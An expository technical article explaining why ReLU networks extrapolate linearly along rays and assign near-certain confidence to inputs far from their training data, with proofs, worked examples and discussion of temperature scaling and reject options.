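# How ReLU Networks Extrapolate Linearly and Grow Overconfident Far from Their Training Data

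## Background on networks, rays and confidence

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. These units are among the most common building blocks in machine learning. If an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, the network's output eventually follows an exact straight line. Usually that line rises or falls without limit. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the probability given to one category then approaches 1. An input unlike anything in the training data can therefore receive a more certain answer than a typical example of the category.

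Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* why overconfidence matters in practice. In driving or medical diagnosis, low confidence on an unfamiliar input can prompt a system to consult a redundant sensor or a human doctor, but this safeguard fails if the network's confidence is high.

### How a network computes its scores

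A feedforward network turns a list of numbers, the input x, into another list by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer first computes Wx + b, where W is a table of numbers called weights and b is a list of constants called biases. A function of this form is called affine, and it is strictly linear only when the constants are zero. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that *linear layer* is a common name for both. The distinction matters here because, far from the origin, the multiplication dominates and the constants have little effect.

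The layer then applies an activation function to each resulting number separately. For ReLU that function is max(0, z), so 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. In the notation of Hein and colleagues, slightly simplified, the whole computation is

g₀ = x,  fₖ = Wₖgₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  gₖ = max(0, fₖ),

repeated for each hidden layer k, with a last layer that stops at f and applies no ReLU. Without the activations the stack would collapse into a single affine function, since an affine function of an affine function is affine again. The zeroing of negative values is the only thing that lets the network bend. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, fit the same definition: they are layers in which certain weights are equal to one another and, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, the missing connections have weight zero.

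An online textbook section, artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, has an example small enough to run by hand. There are three inputs x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and the network should answer with y when x is 1 and with z when x is 0. Two hidden units suffice:

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1),  h₂ = max(0, −x + z).

The output score is s = −5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts it into a probability of "yes". For the input (1, 1, 0), the hidden units are 1 and 0, so the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. The error is about 0.7% on all eight valid inputs. The task is not defined for the input (10, 10, 0), but the first hidden unit is 19 and the score is 185, which puts the probability of "yes" within 10⁻⁸⁰ of 1.

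### From scores to confidence

A classifier with several categories, or classes, outputs one score for each. These scores are its logits, which *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) defines as the numerical output of the final linear layer. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the logarithm of the odds.) The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 2, 1 and 0.

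| Class | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Horse | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, here 0.665. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged, because the common factor e¹⁰⁰ cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between logits, and each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds between two classes by about 2.7. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the gap, so the small network above is a special case.

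The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed classes, so a three-class softmax has no output for "none of these". Its lowest possible confidence is one third, which occurs when it assigns equal probability to all three classes.

### Training data and what lies outside it

A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts a network's weights and biases in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures error on a collection of examples called the training data. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the picture in the table does show a cat, its loss is 0.41. The standard loss adds up these terms over the training examples and contains no term for any other input. The network's outputs on other inputs are therefore a by-product of its architecture and the path that training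 took.

An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different source than the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In a semantic shift, the model receives things for which it has no label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of cats and dogs that receives an airplane. Researchers also call out-of-distribution inputs "near" or "far" according to how much the new things resemble the old ones, but an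 airplane photograph need not be far from a cat photograph in any numerical sense.

Extrapolation means predicting beyond the training data, but researchers define it in at least two ways. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines it as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Under the hull definition, almost everything is extrapolation once inputs have more than about 100 dimensions. For points spread uniformly in a ball of dimension d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion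 for d = 100.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the raw dimension is misleading. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs data, could reduce the last hidden layer of some simple image classifiers to four or eight numbers with little loss of accuracy, and most test images did lie inside the hull in that compressed space. Closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. The two papers disagree over the label "extrapolation", but both give reason to think that the hull is a poor guide to where a network fails. The dispute matters little for what follows, because an input far enough from the training data lies outside both the hull and any bounded support.

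### Distance along a ray

In the theory of ReLU networks, moving "far away" from the training data usually means multiplying an input by a larger and larger number. For a vector v of length 1, the points tv with t ≥ 0 form a ray from the origin, and every input except the origin lies on exactly one such ray. If all training inputs lie within distance R of the origin, then by the triangle inequality, tv is at least t − R away from each of them. So as t grows, the distance from tv to the nearest training input grows without limit, whatever the direction v.

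Restricting a network to a ray turns a function of thousands of variables into a function of one. In the small network above, the score along the ray (t, t, 0) is −5 until t reaches one half and 20t − 15 from there on. Along (0, −t, 0), both hidden units stay at zero and the score stays at −5 however large t gets, which is why we can say only that scores usually grow without limit. A network's far-field behaviour is its output as t tends to infinity.

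Scaling is one choice among several, and the rays it follows depend on how the data are prepared. Subtracting the average image from every picture, for example, moves the origin and produces a different set of rays. Pixels also have a legal range. If an image's brightest pixel is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, scaling the image by more than 1.25 takes it outside that range, and Hein and colleagues note that their result about unbounded inputs does not directly apply to images. If black is zero, darkening an image moves it along its ray towards the origin, which is roughly what happens at nightfall.

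One could instead start each ray at a training example, or measure the distance to the nearest example and ignore direction. One could also measure distance between the network's features (the values in a late hidden layer), assuming they capture what matters about the input, but this can fail badly. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training classes. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had never required features that separate dogs from cats.

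### Being right and signalling doubt

Whether a network's predictions are correct far from its training data is a separate question from whether it signals uncertainty there, but discussions often conflate the two. Xu and colleagues measure correctness using extrapolation error, the average loss over inputs outside the training support. This measure assumes that a true function is defined on those inputs. Hein and colleagues study confidence, and treat low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. A network can meet this requirement even if it misclassifies every distant input.

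It is reasonable to require low confidence far from the training data, but there are exceptions. A classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative should be confident that a million is positive, even if its training data had no number above ten. High confidence far from the data is a fault when neither the data nor the task supports extending the pattern, which is normally the case for images and medical measurements. Under a semantic shift, such as showing an airplane to a classifier of cats and dogs, neither label is correct, so the classifier can at best be uncertain.

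Uncertainty about which known label applies to an input is different from uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution. Softmax probabilities express the first kind, and Li and colleagues argue that methods that infer the second from the first are bound to make mistakes. A blurred photograph of a cat may deserve a low score even though it is ordinary training material, while an airplane that happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs can get a high one. Correcting overconfidence far from the training data would therefore not by itself produce a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs. Using confidence for this purpose is nonetheless common. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a simple baseline in 2016, and Li and colleagues still count it among the most competitive methods.

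### Early evidence

Both complaints are older than the theory. Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, examined reports by Kramer and Leonard that feedforward networks behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. They attributed the behavior to a mismatch between technique and task rather than to the networks themselves. Xu and colleagues cite that paper and one by Haley and Soloway from the same year as early demonstrations that such networks extrapolate badly even on simple polynomials. Both papers appeared long before ReLU became standard, but the difficulty has lasted. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can’t Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, report that long-range forecasting remains elusive for large pretrained time-series models.

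The best-known early case of misplaced confidence comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The paper used an evolutionary algorithm that mutated images and kept those that raised a classifier's score for some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, the algorithm produced images that looked like static but that a ReLU network for handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which classifies photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static, and its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. A second method, which evolved regular patterns, raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 rounds.

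Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier which learns only to divide its input space may assign each class a region much larger than the one its examples occupy. An image deep inside that region would then score high even if it barely resembled the examples. They also cited Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attributed large regions of high confidence to certain models being locally linear and having high-dimensional inputs. The fooling images had ordinary pixel values, and the search selected them for confidence, so they show that such inputs exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. Four years later, Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network is enough to produce high confidence, without a search.

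## Why a ReLU network becomes affine along every ray

Far enough along any ray, a ReLU network's scores are exactly affine functions of the distance travelled. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about confidence depends on this simpler fact, which holds for every choice of weights and biases, trained or not. The proof only requires keeping track of which units are on.

### Masks and linear regions

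For one particular input x, each ReLU amounts to multiplying its value by 1 or by 0. So for that input we can replace the ReLUs of layer k by a mask Mₖ, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W₃M₂(W₂M₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, where

V = W₃M₂W₂M₁W₁,  a = W₃M₂W₂M₁b₁ + W₃M₂b₂ + b₃.

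With more layers, V is still the product of all the weight matrices with the masks between them, and a is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the masks and weight matrices that come after it.

In the small network from the background section, the input (1, 1, 0) turns the unit max(0, x + y − 1) on and the unit max(0, −x + z) off. The score −5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂ becomes 10x + 10y − 15, so V = (10, 10, 0) and a = −15. The same formula holds for every input with x + y > 1 and z ≤ x, because all of these inputs leave the two units in the same states.

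A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one set of masks. For an input to be in the region, each hidden unit's value before the ReLU must be positive if the masks have that unit on, and zero or negative if they have it off. For a unit in the first layer, the inputs that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary of a unit in a later layer can have corners where the masks of earlier layers change. Those masks are constant inside a single region, so the unit's value is affine there and its boundary is flat too. The region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, which makes it convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) proves this layer by layer. With N hidden units there are at most 2^N sets of masks, so the number of regions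 is finite.

The term has other meanings in the literature. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. One of their example networks, with six hidden units, has anywhere from three to seven regions depending on the definition. Some definitions ignore the masks and look only at the function, and their regions need not be convex. Take

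ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

which is a tent: zero up to x = 0, rising to 1 at x = 1, and zero again from x = 2 onwards. If a region is the largest set on which the function follows one formula, the two flat ends form a single region with a gap in the middle. Their masks differ (all units are off on the left and on at the far right), so the definition by masks keeps them apart. The next proof relies on that.

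### Every ray ends in one region

Hein and colleagues show that for every direction v there is a distance T such that tv stays in one linear region for all t ≥ T. They prove this lemma by contradiction in a supplement to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains every point between them. The ray therefore cannot return to a region after leaving it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray changes region only finitely many times as t grows, and then stays in one region.

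A ray that kept changing regions forever would have to re-enter one it had left, because there are only finitely many, but it can't do so because each region is convex. The proof needs both properties. A zigzag that goes up and down forever has convex pieces, but infinitely many of them, so it never becomes straight. A function that jumps back and forth between 0 and 1 forever has only two pieces, but neither is convex because each is scattered along the whole line. Since a ReLU network is continuous, a different proof could use continuity instead of convexity. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a continuous function made from finitely many of them can switch between them only finitely often. The output therefore becomes affine along every ray even under the looser definitions of a region, where regions may not be convex and the first proof can fail.

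Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove a version of the result by induction over layers, which shows more of the mechanism. Along a ray, a first-layer unit receives t(w·v) + b, where w is its row of weights. This expression changes sign at most once. After the last such change in the layer, every first-layer output is either zero or a straight line in t, so every second-layer unit also receives a straight line, which can change sign at most once more. The argument then repeats for each further layer. Ziyin and colleagues state their theorem as a limit, which lets them extend it to smooth relatives of ReLU such as Swish. For ReLU the equality is exact from a finite distance on:

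f(tv) = t·Vv + a for all t ≥ T,

with V and a taken from the final region. The proof by regions never uses the origin, so the same holds for a half-line that starts at a training example.

### The slope is the network without its biases

To find the slope we do not need to know the final region. For t > 0, ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z), so a positive factor can move through the activation. The first layer receives

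W₁(tv) + b₁ = t(W₁v + b₁/t).

The factor t passes through the ReLU, and the next layer receives t times W₂g₁ + b₂/t, where g₁ is the output of the first layer for the input v with its bias divided by t. Carrying on to the last layer, we find that f(tv)/t equals the output of the same network at v with every bias divided by t. As t grows these biases shrink to zero. A network's output depends continuously on its biases, so

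f(tv)/t → f₀(v),

where f₀ is the bias-free network. Since f(tv) is eventually a straight line, f₀(v) is its slope.

Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, call f₀ the homogenized network and show that it stays within a constant distance of f over the whole input space. After the first layer's affine step, the two networks differ by exactly b₁. A ReLU cannot widen a gap. The next weight matrix stretches it by at most the matrix's norm (the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector), and the next bias adds at most its own length. This gives the recursion

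C₁ = ‖b₁‖,  Cₖ = ‖bₖ‖ + ‖Wₖ‖·Cₖ₋₁,

in which the input does not appear. If C is the value for the last layer, f(tv)/t is within C/t of f₀(v), and the constant a in the final straight line is no longer than C.

The bias-free network's slope varies with the direction of the input, so the network is not linear as a whole. Multiplying an input by a positive number t multiplies every hidden value by t and changes no sign, so a linear region that contains v contains the entire ray through v. The regions are therefore cones. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes them, for a single layer, as unbounded pyramids with their only corner at the origin. Far from the origin, the original network's slopes thus come from a finite set of matrices, one for each cone.

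In *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026) use this property to analyze their test of whether a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, fits its data. The test arranges the model's errors in a 6 × 6 grid, which a convolutional network with 18,273 parameters scores. As the sample grows, a systematic misfit pushes the grid further in one direction. If the slope in that direction is positive, the score grows without limit and the test will detect the misfit, given enough data. A single evaluation of the bias-free network shows whether the slope is positive. Ebrahim and colleagues also compute a "blind cone" of directions in which the test fails.

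The slope can also be zero, either because all relevant units switch off, as they do along (0, −t, 0) in the small network, or because their contributions cancel, as in the tent. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) uses such cancellation in a proof. In its example, two classes in three-dimensional space alternate from octant to octant. If a network with one hidden layer separated them, its slope would have to be zero along every ray, and its output would tend, away from finitely many planes, to a constant that depends only on which units are on. The paper uses this to argue that the example needs two hidden layers.

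### A worked example

Consider the network with one input and three hidden units

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x).

Three units allow eight sets of masks, of which four occur.

| Inputs | Units that are on | V | a | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | ReLU(−x) | −1 | 0 | −x |
| x = 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | ReLU(x) | 2 | 0 | 2x |
| x > 1 | ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) | −1 | 3 | 3 − x |

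As x increases from 0, the output rises to a peak at f(1) = 2, returns to zero at x = 3, and then keeps falling forever with slope −1. The output also rises as x decreases from 0, and it keeps rising forever in that direction.

Removing the only non-zero bias, the −1 inside the second unit, gives f₀(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = −x. So f₀(v) is −1 at v = 1, the slope we found on the right, and 1 at v = −1, which matches the rise on the left.

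At t = 10, dividing the bias by 10 and evaluating the network at 1 gives 2 − 3 × 0.9 = −0.7, which equals f(10)/10 because f(10) = −7. This agrees with the scaling identity. The ratio f(t)/t is −0.97 at t = 100 and −0.997 at t = 1,000, so it differs from its limit of −1 by 3/t. The recursion of Hertrich and colleagues gives C = √14, or about 3.74, which is larger than the true maximum gap of 3.

### Which components preserve the property

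*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that composing two continuous piecewise affine functions gives another continuous piecewise affine function. A network is therefore continuous and has finitely many affine pieces if the same is true of each of its components.

| Component | Preserves it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Yes | It is an affine map with repeated weights |
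| Average pooling | Yes | The mean of neighbouring values is linear |
| Max pooling | Yes | max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q) |
| Skip connection | Yes | It adds an earlier layer's output to a later one |
| Leaky ReLU | Yes | The mask holds 1 and a small number α instead of 1 and 0 |
| Batch normalisation at test time | Yes | It shifts and rescales by stored constants |
| Layer normalisation | No | It divides by a spread that depends on the input |
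| Self-attention | No | It averages with weights that depend on the input |

Hein and colleagues list all the components marked "yes" except batch normalisation, which behaves differently in training and testing. During training, it standardises each unit's values with the mean and variance of the current batch, so its output is not an affine function of the input. At test time, standard implementations use stored values instead and compute γ(z − μ)/σ + β, which is affine in z. To form the bias-free network, we remove both shifts, μ and β, and keep the factor γ/σ.

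The slope formula also requires a component to scale with its input when its constants are removed. Every component marked "yes" in the table meets this condition. A ReLU capped at 6 does not, because the cap stops its output from growing. The lemma still applies to it, since it has only three affine pieces.

Self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind current language models, replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. A softmax over products between items supplies the weights. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, note that the softmax makes this operation smooth rather than piecewise affine, so the usual arguments about regions do not apply directly. A continuous function with finitely many affine pieces never changes faster than its steepest piece, but Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant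 of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no maximum rate of change on unbounded inputs. For example, when self-attention is applied to two items, the numbers 0 and u, with all learned weights equal to 1, a small change to the 0 changes that item's output at a rate of 1/2 + u²/4, which is 25.5 for u = 10 and 2,500.5 for u = 100.

Along a single ray, attention's output can still be very close to a straight line. If the items are t and 2t, the output for the first is 2t − t/(1 + e^(t²)), which approaches 2t but never exactly equals it. The output is 3.964 at t = 2 and 5.9996 at t = 3. Su and Liu prove that, away from ties between items, softmax attention approaches a version that selects a single item, with exponentially small error. Layer normalisation has a larger effect, because dividing by the spread removes the growth.

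### Where the last bend lies, and what follows it

The lemma guarantees that a distance T exists but doesn't give its value. If the example used ReLU(x − 1,000,000) instead of ReLU(x − 1), the output would climb for a million units before it turned.

For a given network and ray, however, T is easy to compute. In the final region, the input to each hidden unit is pt + q, where p is the input to the same unit in the bias-free network at v. If no p is zero, the signs of the p values determine the final masks, and the masks determine every q. Once t exceeds −q/p, a unit with p > 0 is on and a unit with p < 0 is off. T is the largest value of −q/p across the hidden units, or zero if none is positive. In the worked example with v = 1, the values of −q/p are 0, 1 and 0, so T = 1.

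A single T may not work for all directions. Suppose a network with inputs x and y has a unit ReLU(y + 1). On a ray from the origin pointing one degree below the x-axis, this unit switches off at a distance of about 57. On a ray a hundredth of a degree below the axis, it switches off at about 5,730. Such bends are shallow. In the one-degree case, the slope of the unit's output changes by only 0.017. The bound C/t holds for all directions at once, so the average slope converges uniformly even though the distance to the last bend can be arbitrarily large.

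Bounds on the number of bends do not show where the bends are. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) proves an upper limit, set by the architecture, on the number of affine pieces along a line segment. With one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve x² with networks of 12 hidden units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the bends were better placed. This experiment concerns behavior inside the training range. How quickly a trained network straightens outside that range depends on gradient descent, which the lemma does not cover.

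The lemma also does not guarantee that the final slope is sensible. Rocha and colleagues stress that a ReLU network extends the affine map of its outermost region indefinitely, whether or not the target continues that way. Even the tangent to x² at x = 4 reaches only 64 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

The slope may not even reflect the trend at the edge of the data. If all the training inputs for the worked example lay between 0 and 1, where the network computes 2x, the unit ReLU(x − 1) would be off for every one of them. If the unit also began training in that state, the data produced no gradient for its weights, and its output weight of −3 is the value assigned by random initialisation. That weight changes the network's slope from 2 to −1 for all x > 1.

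## Why growing scores turn into near-certain predictions

Far along a ray, the logit of every class is a straight line. If one line is steeper than all the others, its lead grows without limit, and the softmax turns a large lead into a probability close to 1. Hein and colleagues made this precise in a theorem about scaled inputs αx, where x is an input and α is a positive factor. (The distance t from the origin is then α times the length of x.)

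The theorem assumes that no linear region's matrix V, which has one row per class, has two identical rows. Under this assumption, for almost every input x there is a class whose probability at αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity. So for any ε > 0, some finite α gives that class a probability of at least 1 − ε.

### The steepest class wins

By the lemma in the previous section, αx stays in one region once α is large enough. In that region the logit of class k is

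fₖ(αx) = αsₖ + aₖ,

where the slope sₖ is the kth row of V multiplied by x, and aₖ is the kth entry of a. Let k be the class with the largest slope. Its lead over another class l is

Δₗ = α(sₖ − sₗ) + (aₖ − aₗ).

The constants may put class k behind at first, but the other term is positive and grows in proportion to α, so class k eventually overtakes every rival. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e to the power of fₖ gives the probability of class k as

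1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δₗ)),

with one term in the sum for each rival. Every lead grows without limit, so every term tends to zero and the probability tends to 1.

The remaining case is a tie, where two classes have the same slope at x. This happens only if the difference between their rows, multiplied by x, is zero. When the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all these hyperplanes together have no volume either, and the theorem therefore holds for "almost every" input.

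Confidence approaches 1 exponentially as the highest logit's lead grows. With K classes, the other classes share a total probability of at most (K − 1)e^(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits. A gap of about 6.9 is enough for 99.9% confidence with two classes, and about 9.1 is enough with ten. Confidence can rise even when every logit falls. If three logits are −α, −2α and −3α, all of them fall as α grows, but at α = 10 the confidence is 0.99995 because the highest logit is 10 above the next.

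The slopes are the logits of the bias-free network at x, so when α is large enough, the full network predicts at αx the class that the bias-free network ranks highest at x. The biases affect only how large α must be. A network can therefore predict one class at x and a different class at αx for every sufficiently large α.

The distance needed for high confidence also depends on the direction. Consider a classifier with two inputs, x and y, whose logits are y and 0. Along the x-axis, the logits are always equal and the confidence stays at 0.5. On a ray one degree above the axis, confidence tends to 1 but reaches 99.9% only at a distance of about 396, and rays closer to the axis require even greater distances. So the theorem does not provide a distance beyond which every input gets a confident answer. If the boundary between two classes extends to infinity, there are uncertain inputs along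 its whole length.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

An obvious remedy is to shrink the logits before the softmax. Temperature scaling does this by dividing them all by the same positive number T, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The division keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class never changes. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox and credit Guo and colleagues with popularizing it for neural networks in 2017.

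Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 0.5α − 1 in favour of class A.

| α | Logit gap | Probability of A | Probability of A with T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.690 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.858 |
| 42 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.982 |
| 92 | 45 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.9999 |

Near α = 0 the network favours class B with a probability of 0.731, so its confidence first falls to 0.5 and then rises. A temperature of 5 lowers confidence throughout the rise, but it still reaches 0.982, at α = 42 instead of α = 10. With a temperature of 1,000, it would reach 0.982 at α = 8,002.

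No fixed temperature can do better. The logits of a bias-free network scale with its input, so the probabilities depend only on α/T, and moving an input five times further out exactly undoes a temperature of 5. With biases the cancellation is only approximate, which is why the table has 42 instead of 50. The theorem restates a familiar fact about the softmax. As the temperature falls to zero, all the probability moves to the class with the highest logit, provided there is only one, and scaling up the input has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

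The usual way of choosing T doesn't help either. Mattei and Loureiro describe how practitioners choose the value that minimises the cross-entropy on a calibration set of fresh labelled examples. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so the fitted value reflects how overconfident the network is on familiar inputs, not on distant ones. If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the best temperature is zero, and the procedure makes the network more confident everywhere. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 to prevent this.

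Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each result. This adds one affine layer to the end of a ReLU network. The result is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies unless the new matrix makes two classes tie. A temperature that depends on the input could prevent the overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro list several methods in which a second neural network computes T. If T grew in proportion to α, the scaled gap would level off, and if it grew faster, the probabilities would become uniform. But someone would have to make the second network produce this growth far from its own training data.

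### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

Another common safeguard is a reject option, which makes the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. In the two-class example, a threshold of 0.99 rejects every input from α = 0 to about α = 11.2 and accepts every input farther from the origin. A stricter threshold only moves this cutoff farther out because, by the theorem, confidence eventually exceeds any value below 1.

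Combining the threshold with a temperature changes little. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the logit gap. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this formula to analyse when temperature scaling can change the order in which a classifier accepts inputs. It can't with two classes, because a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. To accept every input with a gap of at least 4, engineers set the threshold at 0.982 for T = 1 and at 0.690 for T = 5, and the scaled input passes at α = 10 in both cases.

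With more classes, changing the temperature T can change the order of inputs by confidence. In the paper's example, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. The paper treats such reversals as extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with the success of ODIN, a detection method that relies on a very high temperature. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that ODIN clearly improved on the plain softmax baseline by using T = 1,000 and a small change to each input, and that the temperature contributed more than the input change.

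Their explanation of why ODIN works also shows why it fails far from the training data. At a very high temperature, every input's confidence is close to 1/K, and the small differences between inputs depend mainly on the sum of the top logit's leads over the others. This sum tends to be larger for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, so a threshold can separate them. But along a ray, every lead eventually grows linearly, and so does their sum, so an input far enough out scores higher than any training example. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN changes the input in the direction that increases confidence, which doesn't help detect an input whose confidence is already too high.

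Replacing confidence with another measure of uncertainty does not help much. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to several such measures, including entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. As a single network's confidence tends to 1, its entropy tends to zero, so the network appears as certain about distant inputs as about the easiest training examples.

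The theorem doesn't fully support Hein and colleagues' conclusion that no technique that works on a classifier's output can identify these inputs. A rule could reject inputs whose logit gap is larger than any gap in the training data. If those gaps never exceeded 20, the rule would catch the input at α = 92 but miss the one at α = 20, whose gap is 9. It would have to use the logits, because in the standard 64-bit number format a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 37. Hein and colleagues see a different architecture as the lasting remedy. They point to radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, as classifiers that do become uncertain far from the training data.

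### Moving only some of the inputs

The theorem multiplies every input feature by the same factor, but unfamiliar data often differ in only one feature. For example, a patient may be older than anyone in the training data but otherwise ordinary. Ulmer and Cinà showed that scaling a single feature is enough to drive confidence to 1, under a somewhat stronger condition on V. This is consistent with the earlier result that a network becomes affine along any half-line. When only one feature changes, the slopes of the class scores are the entries in one column of V. If that feature increases far enough, the network predicts the class with the largest entry.

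Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, needed a version of the theorem that allows any group of inputs to be scaled while the rest stay fixed. Their models predict the stage of a patient's disease from brain scan features and a date. The date can run years past the training period while the scan features stay within their usual range. In their proof, the fixed inputs contribute a constant to each first-layer unit, which can be added to the unit's bias. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs are all scaled, so the original theorem applies.

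Hoffmann and Klein carry over the theorem's condition unchanged, which is not quite enough. Suppose V has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3) in every region. The rows differ, but scaling only the first input raises both logits equally, so the gap between them never changes. The condition has to hold for the columns that belong to the scaled inputs. Ulmer and Cinà do require this, by ruling out equal entries in the column of the feature they scale. (They also rule out zeros anywhere in V, which the argument about the steepest class does not need.)

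### Can two classes have the same slope?

The proof needs only a single largest slope, which is less than the theorem assumes. If three classes have slopes 3, 1 and 1, confidence still tends to 1 despite the tie between the lower two. If the slopes are 3, 3 and 1, the top two classes share the probability in a ratio that depends on their constants, and confidence levels off below 1. So confidence tends to 1 exactly when the bias-free network has a single highest logit at x, which can be checked by evaluating that network once.

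One kind of network always has a region where two rows of V are identical, although Hein and colleagues call this "hardly imaginable" for a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. In this kind of network, the first layer is fully connected, has no more units than there are inputs, and has full row rank, meaning that no unit's row of weights is a linear combination of the others. The equations W₁x = (−1, −1, …, −1) then have a solution x. At the point αx, the input to each unit is −α plus its bias, so every unit outputs zero once α exceeds the largest bias. Beyond that point, the later layers receive only zeros and the logits stop changing. V is therefore zero, all its rows are identical, and confidence stays constant.

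The same happens for every x at which all entries of W₁x are negative. These inputs form an open cone, which has positive volume, so "almost every" doesn't exclude these exceptions. The argument doesn't depend on how the weights were set, so it also holds after training.

A network's confidence can be high even where its score stays constant, because the biases of the later layers determine its level. In the three-input network from the background section, for example, both hidden units eventually switch off in one sixth of all directions, such as (0, −1, −1). The score then stays at −5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993 in "no".

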